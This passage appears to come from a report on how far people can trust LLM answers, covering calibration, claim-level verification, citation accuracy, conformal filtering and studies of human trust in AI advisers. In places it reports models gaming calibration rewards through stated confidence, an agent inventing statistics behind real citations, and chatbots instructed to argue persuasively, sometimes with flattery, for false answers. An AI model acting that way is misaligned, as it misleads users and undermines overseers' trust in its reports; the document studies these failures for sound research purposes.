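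The studies cast doubt on whether models have much private knowledge of their own errors, but they do not show that a model's confidence in a finished answer is useless. They also suggest that another model's confidence in the adviser's answer may be about as informative as the adviser's own, and that averaging the confidence of several models may be better than either.

### The price of filtering out errors

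Yona and colleagues show how many correct answers an adviser has to withhold to reduce its errors when its confidence separates right from wrong only moderately well. They simulated 25,000 answers, of which 25% were wrong. The confidence scores were almost perfectly calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, near the bottom of the 0.70 to 0.85 range they found in published tests on realistic factual questions. The adviser answered only if its confidence was above a threshold, and otherwise said it did not know. To cut wrong answers from 25% to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

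The 5% is a share of all the questions, including those the adviser declined to answer. Out of every 100 questions, it gave 36 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, and withheld 39 correct answers and 20 wrong ones. So about 12% of the 41 answers that users saw were wrong. An adviser whose confidence better separated its correct answers from its wrong ones would withhold fewer correct answers for the same error rate.

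| AUROC | Correct answers given | Wrong answers given | Correct answers withheld | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 75 | 25 | 0 | 25% |
| 0.71 | 36 | 5 | 39 | 12% |
| 0.85 | 54 | 5 | 21 | 8% |
| 0.95 | 71 | 5 | 4 | 7% |

The councillor would probably want no more than 5% of the answers she sees to be wrong. With the distributions that Yona and colleagues used for an AUROC of 0.71, the adviser would have to withhold about 97% of its correct answers to meet that limit. That figure depends on the exact shape of the simulated scores at the very top of the scale, so it should not be applied to real models, but it shows how quickly the loss of correct answers can grow.

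Yona and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that an AUROC of 0.95 was far above anything reported for questions that depend on knowledge. In September, Meyer and colleagues reported 0.956 and 0.959 for the best signal from each of their two models. They used fairly easy trivia, and each model made only eight or nine errors, so the results do not show that the problem is solved for obscure facts. The results do suggest that the share of correct answers lost when filtering out errors varies a great deal between kinds of question, so an overseer would need the AUROC for the kind she asks.

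### Matching the wording to the model's uncertainty

Yona and colleagues propose that models should hedge uncertain answers instead of withholding them. Suppose a model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are correct. If it withholds all 100, users lose 60 correct answers. If it gives all 100 and adds "probably" to each, users get the 60 correct answers, and the 40 wrong ones come with a warning.

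For this to help, the hedges have to vary with the model's uncertainty about each claim. Yona and colleagues call this faithful uncertainty and measure it in three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question many times. Its internal confidence in a claim is the share of the repeated answers that do not contradict the claim.
2. Estimate how likely a reader would think the claim is, judging only by its wording. Another language model usually makes this estimate.
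3. Find the gap between the two numbers for each claim, average the gaps over the whole answer, and subtract the result from 1.

Suppose the adviser states flatly that the town laid its pipes in 1938 and that replacing them will cost £4 million. A reader would take each statement to be 95% likely. When asked repeatedly, the adviser always gives the same date, but 40% of its cost estimates contradict the £4 million, so its internal confidence is 100% for the date and 60% for the cost. The gaps between the reader's impression and the internal confidence are 0.05 and 0.35, which average 0.20, so the answer scores 0.80. If the adviser instead wrote that the cost "may well be around £4 million", and a reader took that to mean 65%, the score would rise to 0.95.

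Current models do poorly on a version of this measure that gives equal weight to every level of confidence. A model whose wording was unrelated to its internal confidence would score 0.5, and leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

Yona and colleagues argue that faithful uncertainty is easier to achieve than truth, because the model already contains everything it needs to hedge correctly. That is plausible, but it also limits what the hedges can tell a reader. If the adviser says 1938 all ten times and the town really laid its pipes in 1926, a faithful adviser will state without a hedge that they date from 1938. Yona and colleagues call these errors honest mistakes and expect only better knowledge to remove them. They may be common, since every repeated answer agreed with the wrong one in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors in the trivia test, and a faithful model would have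 stated those four without a hedge.

They also suggest using the word "hallucination" only for errors that a model states confidently. By that definition, a model can hallucinate less by hedging more, while making just as many false claims. Whether users are better off depends on how they react to the hedges. The councillor, told that a cost "may well be" £4 million, still has to decide what to do with that figure.

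It is also hard to teach a model to express doubt that matches its internal uncertainty. If its training examples include "I don't know" as the response to a question it can answer, it learns to express doubt it doesn't have. "I don't know" examples that were right at the start of training become wrong as the model learns more. A model could also pick up a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions an obscure person. This would look like real uncertainty without depending on the model's internal state.

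### Training that rewards calibrated confidence

Developers often train reasoning models by giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Answering "I don't know" also earns 0, so guessing never earns a model less, and sounding certain does not reduce its reward.

Damani and colleagues at MIT proposed a different reward in 2025. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the reward is

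c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The part in brackets is the penalty from the Brier score. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Stating the honest 60% gives the model the highest average reward. In general, a model with probability p of being right maximizes its average reward by stating p, and that reward is p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that Damani and colleagues proved this result for a class of scoring rules.

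Some other rules that reward honest forecasts don't have this property. One common penalty, which has no upper limit, is based on the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. Under it, a model that has a 30% chance of being right and honestly says so earns −0.31 on average, but it could earn 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, the honest answer earns 0.09 and the deliberate error still earns 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models trained on realistic datasets gamed some rewards in this general way, through their stated confidence.

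Even a sound reward may not produce finely graded confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that after this kind of training, models still used only a few numbers and gave the same ones to right and wrong answers. It proposes taking the confidence directly from the network instead of having the model write a number. This gave the best accuracy and calibration of the methods it compared on mathematics and programming. A computer can check answers in both subjects, which makes the training signal reliable. Rewarding calibrated confidence about the cost of replacing a town's pipes would be much harder.

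The companies' published rules for their models call for something close to faithful uncertainty. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, says the model should be calibrated, acknowledge when it is uncertain or lacks knowledge, and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should express uncertainty when doing so would or should affect what the user does, and take particular care when the stakes are high. They should default to ordinary language rather than percentages unless the user asks for numbers, so the councillor would normally have to request her "95%".

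## Checking claims from outside the model

Asking an adviser the same question again can't reveal an error that it repeats every time. Finding such an error requires comparing the claim with something outside the adviser, such as a document, a web page or another model's judgment. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026) describes a pipeline that automatically checks and scores each claim in an answer.

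### From one answer to five scores

The councillor's advice might arrive as a single paragraph:

"The town laid its lead pipes in 1938, and a 2019 article found that such pipes release more lead as they age. The law allows at most 10 micrograms of lead per litre. If the pipes stay in the ground, the water will exceed this limit within five years. Replacing them will cost about £4 million."

The pipeline has five stages:

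1. Generate. The adviser writes this answer, then answers the same question several more times.
2. Split. Another model breaks the first answer into claims of at most 15 words. It replaces words such as "they" and "this", so that each claim makes sense on its own.
3. Verify. A checker judges each claim. It can be a language model working from memory, or a system that uses retrieved documents or a web search.
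4. Score. The checker's verdict becomes a number from 0 to 1. The score for the claim is α × (share of the repeated answers that contain it) + (1 − α) × (checker's number), where the weight α is tuned for each model.
5. Recalibrate and combine. Claims that people have already marked true or false show how far the scores need correcting. A user who wants one number for the whole answer can take the mean or the lowest score.

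The illustrative scores below weight repetition and the checker equally. The correction is temperature scaling with a temperature of 2, which takes the square root of the odds. It would suit an adviser if claims that scored 90% (odds of 9 to 1) were true only 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1).

| Claim | Share of repeated answers | Checker | Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal limit of 10 micrograms | 100% | 96% | 98% | 87.5% |
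| Finding of the 2019 article | 90% | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| Pipes laid in 1938 | 90% | 70% | 80% | 67% |
| Over the limit within five years | 80% | 80% | 80% | 67% |
| Cost of £4 million | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The councillor can see that the cost is the weakest claim and check it first. She could not have seen this from the mean score of 69% for the whole answer.

Abbasli and colleagues ran their tests on six models, all well behind the best of late 2026: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They give no result for their own method on GPT-4. The TriviaQA question set contains ordinary trivia, while TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions. The table compares the expected calibration error of their method with that of the best method that scored whole answers.

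| Model | TriviaQA, claim scores | TriviaQA, best whole-answer method | TruthfulQA, claim scores | TruthfulQA, best whole-answer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.506 | 0.154 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.123 | 0.010 | 0.376 | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.126 | 0.044 | 0.419 | 0.066 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.087 | 0.047 | 0.066 | 0.314 |
| GPT-4o | 0.006 | 0.027 | 0.412 | 0.118 |

Claim scores had a lower error than the best rival in only two of the ten comparisons. Choosing the best rival after seeing the results favours the rivals, and none of them shows a user which claim to doubt. Still, splitting an answer into claims did not by itself make the scores trustworthy.

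The best result, 0.006 for GPT-4o on trivia, came from repetition alone, because the tuning had given the checker no weight. The scores were well calibrated, but they were worse than GPT-4o's token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.62 compared with 0.77.

On the misconceptions, GPT-4o's scores came entirely from the checker. Their AUROC was 0.37, which is worse than chance, so false claims tended to score higher than true ones. Abbasli and colleagues conclude that such questions need either outside evidence or cross-examination, in which one model questions another to expose contradictions. Cross-examination cut GPT-4o's calibration error to 0.112, but it takes about ten model calls per question, compared with six for the pipeline and one for an ordinary answer. Outside evidence remained untested, because the checker's numbers came from verbalised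 confidence or token probabilities, not documents.

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave their checkers a reference text. A small model trained to judge whether one text implies another did as well as, or better than, large language models asked to score each claim, and it used less than a hundredth of the computation. But the researchers assumed that somebody had already found a text containing the answer. For the date of one town's pipes, finding that text may take more effort than checking the claim against it.

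### What splitting loses

Abbasli and colleagues inspected 50 examples by hand and found splitting errors in roughly 8% to 12% of claims. If the rate is 10% and errors are independent, about 41% of five-claim answers will contain at least one badly split claim.

Some of these errors leave two statements joined, so one score covers both. Others remove context. For example, the adviser said the water would exceed the limit if the pipes stayed in the ground. A splitter trying to keep within 15 words might drop that condition and write "The town's water will exceed the legal lead limit within five years". If the council replaces the pipes, the shortened claim will probably turn out false even if the original was right.

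A reasoning model's chain of thought contains intermediate steps and discarded ideas, so Abbasli and colleagues recommend splitting only the final answer into claims.

Checking claims one by one also doesn't reveal what an answer leaves out. All five claims could be true even if the adviser failed to mention that the town had relined half of its pipes.

### Whether citations support the claims

Many AI advisers now cite sources for their statements. The cited page may not exist, may not support the statement, or may support it but be wrong.

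*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that between 3% and 13% of the web addresses that models cited were fabricated. A reader can catch a fabricated address by clicking on it. Checking whether a real page supports the statement takes longer, and citations to real pages that don't support the statement seem to be more common than fabricated addresses.

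*DeepTRACE* (2025) measured citation accuracy in August 2025 for AI search engines and for deep research agents, which search the web in many steps and write long reports. An earlier test, DRBench, gave higher figures, from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured citation recall in three leading open-source research systems. Citation recall is the share of statements needing a source that are fully supported by their citations.

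| Test | Systems | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepTRACE* | AI search engines | Citation accuracy | 40–68% |
| *DeepTRACE* | Deep research agents | Citation accuracy | 31–79% |
| DRBench | Commercial research and search systems | Citation accuracy | 78–94% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | AI-Q | Citation recall | 58.7% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | MS-Agent | Citation recall | 28.5% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | TrajectoryKit | Citation recall | 7.1% |

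A statement with no citation lowers recall but does not affect citation precision, which measures the accuracy of only the citations the system gave. In a larger test of AI-Q, recall was 64.5% and citation precision was 87.6%, so its main fault was missing or incomplete citations.

TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, had a worse fault. About 95% of the errors in its reports were hallucinations, and it often cited a real source for a precise statistic it had invented. To a councillor, "lead levels rise by 37% per decade" followed by a link may look like the best-supported sentence in the report.

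Hirsch and colleagues also traced where the errors began. In these systems, some models search, some write notes, and one assembles the report. In AI-Q, the model that assembled the report introduced 84.7% of the errors. Telling it not to use information without a citation raised recall by about five percentage points. A language model did all the marking, and its labels matched those of human annotators for 76% of the 50 sentences they checked, so small differences between figures mean little.

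Sources can also lose their context, because the systems often pass on short extracts instead of whole documents. In AI-Q, 3.8% of these extracts were misleading or impossible to interpret without the surrounding text, and in MS-Agent, 6.4% were. For example, an extract saying that lead levels doubled in five years might omit that the paragraph was about unusually acidic water.

A statement can be false even when its source fully supports it, because the source may be wrong. If 78% of an adviser's citations support their statements, and 95% of those sources are correct, then about 74% of the cited statements have a correct supporting source. Some of the other 26% will still be true, because an adviser can attach a bad citation to a true statement. The support rate therefore affects how much a citation should raise the councillor's confidence in a claim, but it is not the probability that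 the claim is true. The checker also needs to be independent of the adviser, just as a second adviser would.

### Claims that no source can settle

Abbasli and colleagues list predictions among the claims their pipeline can't verify. In the councillor's table, the forecast has the same corrected score as the date, 67%, but it is harder to check. A contract in the archive could confirm the date, while no document records what the water will contain in five years. The correction for the forecast also relies on claims that somebody has already marked true or false, and few of those are likely to be five-year forecasts about lead.

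A checker can still examine what a forecast depends on, such as the latest lead readings, how fast they have risen, and the base rate for similar towns. A web page that makes the same forecast would be much weaker evidence.

Documents can't fully settle a value judgement, such as a claim by the adviser that replacing the pipes is worth £4 million. They can inform the estimates of the cost and the harm from lead, but they can't determine how much the town should pay to prevent that harm. Since a probability of truth doesn't suit such a statement, a pipeline should label it as a judgement and leave it unscored.

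### Why claim scores do not carry over to the answer

Ten independent claims that are each 95% reliable will all be true only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), about the same as the councillor's five claims at 90%. For the whole answer to be 95% reliable, each claim would have to be about 99.5% reliable.

The chance of an error-free answer also depends on whether the errors occur together. If an answer makes ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right can be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 95% if all the claims come from one table that is either entirely right or entirely wrong, and 50% if the errors never coincide, so that each bad answer contains exactly one.

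Multiplying the councillor's five corrected scores gives about 15%. The chance that the whole answer is right cannot exceed the lowest score, 50%, so the mean of 69% is too high an estimate of that chance. The mean is a reasonable estimate of the share of claims that are true.

One claim in an argument can also be the reason for another. The adviser bases the forecast on the claims that the pipes are old and that old pipes release more lead. If the town really laid them in 1978, the forecast might still come true, but the adviser's reason for it would be wrong. A checker that scores each sentence separately can miss this because it doesn't test whether one claim follows from the others.

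### Deleting claims to limit errors

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, avoid the problem of combining scores by setting a limit for the whole answer. Their method, conformal factuality, deletes low-scoring claims so that the chance of leaving in any false claim stays below that limit, which the user chooses. The scores only have to rank claims, so they don't need to be calibrated or even be probabilities. A better ranking means fewer deletions.

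With 99 labelled answers and a limit of 10%, the method works like this:

1. People mark every claim in the 99 answers as true or false, and the system scores every claim.
2. For each answer, the system finds the lowest cut-off that would delete all the false claims. If an answer has true claims scoring 95%, 80% and 40% and a false one scoring 60%, it needs a cut-off of 60%. The true claim at 40% goes too. An answer with no false claims needs a cut-off of zero.
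3. The system sorts the 99 cut-offs and takes the 90th smallest. In general, for n answers and a limit of α, it takes the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
4. In every new answer, it deletes all the claims that score at or below this cut-off.

The new answer also needs some cut-off, but nobody knows what it is. If the new answer resembles the labelled ones, its cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places when all 100 cut-offs are ranked. In 90 of those places, it is no higher than the 90th smallest labelled cut-off, so the filter removes every false claim. The chance that a false claim survives is therefore at most 10%.

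If the 90th smallest cut-off is 70%, the councillor's filtered answer would keep the legal limit (87.5%) and the finding of the 2019 article (75%), but lose the date, the cost and the forecast. The shorter answer is more likely to be free of errors, but it no longer helps her decide whether to replace the pipes.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4. They scored each claim by asking GPT-4 the same question five more times and counting how often the claim appeared. Before filtering, about a quarter of its short biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised that share to about 80% but deleted around half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, filtering raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points and deleted about a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, it achieved a similar gain by deleting about a tenth.

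The guarantee is only as reliable as the labels. Mohri and Hashimoto marked each claim as factual, subjective, unverifiable or false, and counted subjective claims as factual. Under that rule, a statement that replacement is worth £4 million could never count as an error.

### What the guarantee assumes

The method assumes that the new question and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. If testers collect trivia questions and users ask about water mains, the proof no longer applies.

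Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption fails. They set cut-offs using claims that GPT-4 had written, then applied those cut-offs to answers from smaller models. The share of error-free answers fell below the target in some tests, most clearly in mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the labelled answers restored the guarantee, but the filter then deleted everything from many more answers.

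The filter can become less reliable even when the model and the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models after changing how randomly they chose words or how precisely the computer stored their internal numbers. Tests that kept these settings fixed substantially overstated how reliable the filter would be after a change. A company might change such settings to save money, and the councillor would probably never know.

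Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over answers, so, like good overall calibration, it can hide poor results on one group of questions. A filter meets its 10% limit if 95% of its answers to 900 questions about well-known subjects are error-free but only 45% of its answers to 100 questions about obscure subjects are. A councillor's questions about her own town probably belong to the second group.

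The guaranteed share of error-free answers is also an average over the possible sets of labelled answers. With 99 labelled answers and a 10% error limit, the true share typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points, depending on which 99 the testers collected.

Finally, an empty answer counts as error-free. If the filter empties 40 out of 100 answers and leaves an error in 10 of the others, it has met a 10% limit. But 10 of the 60 answers that users can read, or 17%, contain an error. Chen and colleagues found that empty and uninformative answers became common when they set strict limits, and they recommend reporting results for non-empty answers separately.

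### Cut-offs that depend on the question

One remedy for the averaging problem is to set cut-offs so that the guarantee holds within each group of questions. Liu and Wu found that a single cut-off worked well across their test biographies as a whole but failed for some groups of people. They corrected this with an algorithm related to multicalibration that adjusts cut-offs instead of scores.

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, grouped biographies by how many people had viewed the person's Wikipedia page. When they filtered claims with the same cut-off for everybody, the biographies' reliability varied with the person's fame. Their conditional method made reliability nearly equal by keeping more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones. They had to allow up to three false claims per biography, because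 a stricter rule would have deleted too much or guaranteed too little.

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) notes that small groups get stricter cut-offs and keep fewer claims. If testers have only nine labelled answers about lead pipes and set a 10% limit, the rule uses the ninth smallest cut-off (10 × 0.9 = 9), which is the highest that any of the nine answers needed. With eight answers, the rule still requires the ninth smallest cut-off, which doesn't exist, so the filter has to delete every claim.

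In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) train a small network to predict from a question's wording how strict the cut-off should be, then adjust the claim scores to match. This avoids having to choose groups. They aimed for 80% of Mistral-7B's answers to be error-free. With a single cut-off, 73% of answers about landmarks and 86% of answers about inventions were error-free. With the adaptive method, the figures were 79% and 81%.

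The adaptive method improved fairness between topics but saved few claims. Both methods deleted roughly 80% to 90% of all claims, including about 82% of the correct ones, and left fewer than four claims in an average answer.

Better confidence scores can help the filter keep more claims. Cherian and colleagues learned how to combine four kinds of score to keep as many claims as possible. On medical questions, with a 10% limit, this raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%.

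They also tried limiting deletions and letting the guarantee vary. Their level-adaptive method aims to keep at least 70% of the claims in each answer, and reports how likely the result is to be error-free. In one example, a GPT-3.5 answer about how often people need a shingles vaccine had to be almost entirely deleted to meet a fixed 90% guarantee, but nearly all of it could be kept at 63%. The reported probabilities were well calibrated in tests, but they ranged only from about 50% to 85%.

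| Method | Answers tested | Chance that no error remains | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off (Mohri and Hashimoto) | GPT-4 biographies | 80% | About half |
| Simple scores (Cherian and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 on medicine | 90% | 24% |
| Learned scores (Cherian and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 on medicine | 90% | 39% |
| Level-adaptive (Cherian and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 on medicine | 50–85%, stated for each answer | At least 70% in most answers |
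| Adaptive cut-off (Rubashevskii and colleagues) | Mistral-7B on eight topics | 80% | 8–19%, depending on the topic |

The filters deleted so much mainly because these models made many errors. If at least 90% of a newer model's answers were error-free, a 10% error limit would usually require few or no deletions. The filters would again delete a lot on questions that were hard for the newer model.

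The level-adaptive method is probably the most useful of these for the councillor. She would keep most of the advice and learn that it had, say, a 60% chance of being free of errors. But she would still need the separate claim scores to decide what to check, because the 60% applies to the answer as a whole.

### Filtering an argument

Deleting claims one at a time can ruin an argument. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from algebra. The ordinary filter removed a true equation because its score was low, but kept the next step, which used that equation. Every remaining statement was true, but a reader could no longer follow the solution.

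Their method uses GPT-4o to draw a graph of which claims depend on which others. When the filter deletes a claim, it also deletes everything that depends on it. In the councillor's answer, removing the article's finding would also remove the forecast, however high the forecast's own score was. People label the example answers by a stricter standard, which requires each step to follow from the question, accepted facts and earlier steps. The method then calculates the cut-off as before.

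On competition mathematics problems, 90% of the filtered solutions met this standard, and they kept close to 80% of the original claims. The researchers then gave the filtered solutions back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps. With a 10% limit, its error rate fell from 28% to about 11%, compared with about 17% when it started from the ordinary filter's solutions.

A correct argument can still stop before its conclusion. With the same limit, only 64% of the error-free solutions contained the correct final answer, the same share as with the ordinary filter. GPT-4o also did poorly at drawing the graphs for long solutions, and the graphs for biographies made no sense, because facts about a person's life mostly don't follow from one another. Advice like the councillor's falls in between, because the forecast depends on several other claims but the date and the legal limit don't.

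## How people carry trust from one AI answer to the next

If the councillor has no score for a claim, she has to rely on her impression of the adviser, and much of that impression comes from its earlier answers. Psychologists study such impressions with an experiment called the judge–advisor system, in which a participant answers a question, receives advice, and may then revise the answer. If the councillor guesses that the town laid its pipes in 1960, the adviser says 1940, and she settles on 1950, she has moved halfway towards the advice. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes the size of this move as a behavioural measure of trust that is more informative than a yes or no. When a question has only two possible answers, researchers record whether the participant switches to the adviser's answer and how much her confidence changes.

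These measures show how much people rely on advice, but not whether they should. To find that out, researchers control how often each adviser is right and check whether people rely more on the more accurate ones. They also vary whether participants learn the correct answers along the way, since people outside the laboratory often don't.

### Five conversations with one adviser

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments of this kind with chatbots. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe moves a rock from the canoe into the pool. (It falls.) The questions were tricky, and students got only about half of them right.

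Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answer after each conversation. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for an assigned answer, true or false. Over the first four conversations, a "helpful" adviser was always right, a "mixed" one was right half the time, and an "unhelpful" one was always wrong. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how many participants switched to its answer.

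| Experiment | Participant's own view on the last question | Learned the correct answers? | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Very unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | Very unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (203 students) | Sure, and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (same group) | Sure, and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |

In the second experiment, four false answers in a row did not reduce trust in the unhelpful adviser. The third experiment confirmed this by randomly assigning students to learn the correct answers or not. Without that feedback, the unhelpful adviser did slightly better than the helpful one, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

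In the third experiment, the adviser's last answer was always false, so everyone who switched to it gave up a correct answer. Feedback protected students with an unhelpful adviser. With it, 21% of them switched, compared with 48% without it. But when the adviser had been right four times, 67% of the students who knew this switched, compared with 38% of those who didn't. The students who knew had reasonably concluded that the adviser was generally reliable, but that conclusion misled them about a single claim.

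Students without feedback did notice some of the false claims. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first four conversations of the second experiment, they accepted the helpful adviser's true answers 83% of the time and the unhelpful adviser's false ones 53% of the time. Afterwards, they estimated that the helpful adviser had made fewer errors. Yet they followed both advisers equally on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

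People didn't fully act on feedback even when it confirmed the adviser's errors. Students in the first experiment rated the unhelpful adviser's reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, but 61% still followed it. The researchers calculated that about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were. Many also couldn't tell whether the adviser was making honest mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

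Trust in the helpful adviser was high from the start, although the researchers had expected it to build up as the adviser proved itself. In the fourth experiment, participants who disagreed with the AI in their first conversation switched to its answer 83% of the time, before the AI had any track record. A good record could therefore raise their trust only a little, while a bad one could lower it a great deal if they learned about it.

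### AI advisers, human advisers and the truth

In the fourth experiment, 263 adults recruited online, rather than students, discussed their answers with either GPT-5 or another participant, and all of them received feedback. Across all conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed from the start, people ended up with their adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was the AI and 65% of the time when it was a human.

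A good record also helped the AI more than it helped human advisers. In the last conversation, 90% of people switched to the AI's answer if it had been right every time, compared with 55% if it had been right half the time. The figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers didn't tell people which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those with an AI guessed correctly. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' messages.

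These results do not show that people would trust a chatbot more than a water engineer, because the human advisers were ordinary participants. In about half of the conversations, they had to argue against their own answer. Even when assigned a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. Listeners who heard bad reasons for a correct answer may have given the human adviser little credit for being right.

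Jones and colleagues tested whether true claims are easier to argue for, which could let people recognize them without knowing the adviser's record. They combined conversations from all four experiments in which the record gave no clue to whether the current answer was true. When the AI disagreed with people, it won them over 81% of the time if its answer was true and 71% if it was false, a likelihood ratio of only 81 ÷ 71, or about 1.14. If the adviser's answer is as likely to be true as false, finding its argument convincing should raise the councillor's confidence in it from 50% to only about 53%.

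The advantage depended on how sure people were beforehand.

| Initial confidence in own answer | Won over by a true answer | Won over by a false answer | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1.01 |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 1.28 |

The percentages are estimates from a statistical model. They suggest that the truth gives almost no protection to people who are unsure, as most people are when they consult an adviser. The advantage also disappeared when the AI gave a one-line hint without any argument, so conversation seems to expose some weak positions. GPT-4.5 occasionally abandoned a false answer under questioning. GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations, though the researchers had by then removed the questions on which GPT-4.5 gave in most often.

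The benefit may also come from what the model learned in training rather than from the truth itself. If a model argues best for the answer it would have given anyway, it would be just as persuasive about a false date it had learned. Participants who rated themselves more expert were no harder to mislead, while those who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to mislead. Of the tactics the researchers examined, flattery had the strongest link with success, but they did not vary it at random, so they cannot say it caused people to switch.

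### One chatbot for many tasks

The questions in those experiments were all similar. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied what happens when people use the same AI for different tasks. They recruited 240 US adults online and gave each three tasks, in varying order: spotting grammar errors, planning one-day trips, and answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, the participant chose whether to answer or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time. The researchers had written the AI's answers in advance so that 30% were right on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures.

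Participants carried some of their trust in the AI from one task to the next. If one person's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher than another's at the end of a task, it was about 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. The lower figure accounts for some people being more optimistic about AI in general.

Biswas and colleagues are too strict in treating all of this carry-over as irrational on the grounds that the tasks are unrelated. A user who knows nothing about an AI's trip planning can reasonably take how well it handles grammar as weak evidence, just as shrinkage draws on a broader reference class. The AI's accuracy varied from 30% to 90% between tasks, so little carry-over was justified here, but participants could not have known that when they began their second task.

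Participants also adjusted their beliefs too slowly within each task. To calculate how far they should have moved, the researchers first asked what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Suppose a participant starts at 60% and expects to move to 68% after a correct answer or 48% after an error. In the shrinkage formula, those numbers fit a starting belief worth four observations, and the formula then gives the Bayesian belief after each later answer. On average, participants moved about half as far as the formula implies, so an error in the first round would lower this participant's belief by about 6 points instead of 12. Participants probably answered the hypothetical questions imprecisely, and that alone could make the measured shortfall larger than the real one.

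The two habits can reinforce each other when a person uses one chatbot for everything. Suppose the councillor uses hers mostly to draft letters, which it does well, so she starts with 80% confidence in its forecasts and gives that figure the weight of four observations. Only 40% of its forecasts actually come true. After ten forecasts, four of them right, Bayes's theorem would lower her confidence to (3.2 + 4) ÷ 14, or about 51%. If she moved half as far, she would still be at about 66%. Both figures assume she learns how each forecast turned out, but hers take five years, so she may go on believing 80%.

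Carry-over can also make people use an AI too little. Someone who has just watched it fail at grammar may answer the picture questions unaided, although the AI answers about 90% of them correctly. Participants let the AI answer more often when they thought it was accurate, and less often when they felt confident in themselves. Those who trusted automation more in general also started with a higher belief in the AI's accuracy, before seeing it answer anything in that task. Each extra point on a five-point scale of trust in automation went with a starting belief about 8 points higher.

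### Judging an adviser by agreement

People who never learn the correct answers can still compare an adviser's answers with their own. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019), participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and judged which contained more. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. Participants then heard the opinion of one of four computer-controlled advisers and could revise their answer. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%.

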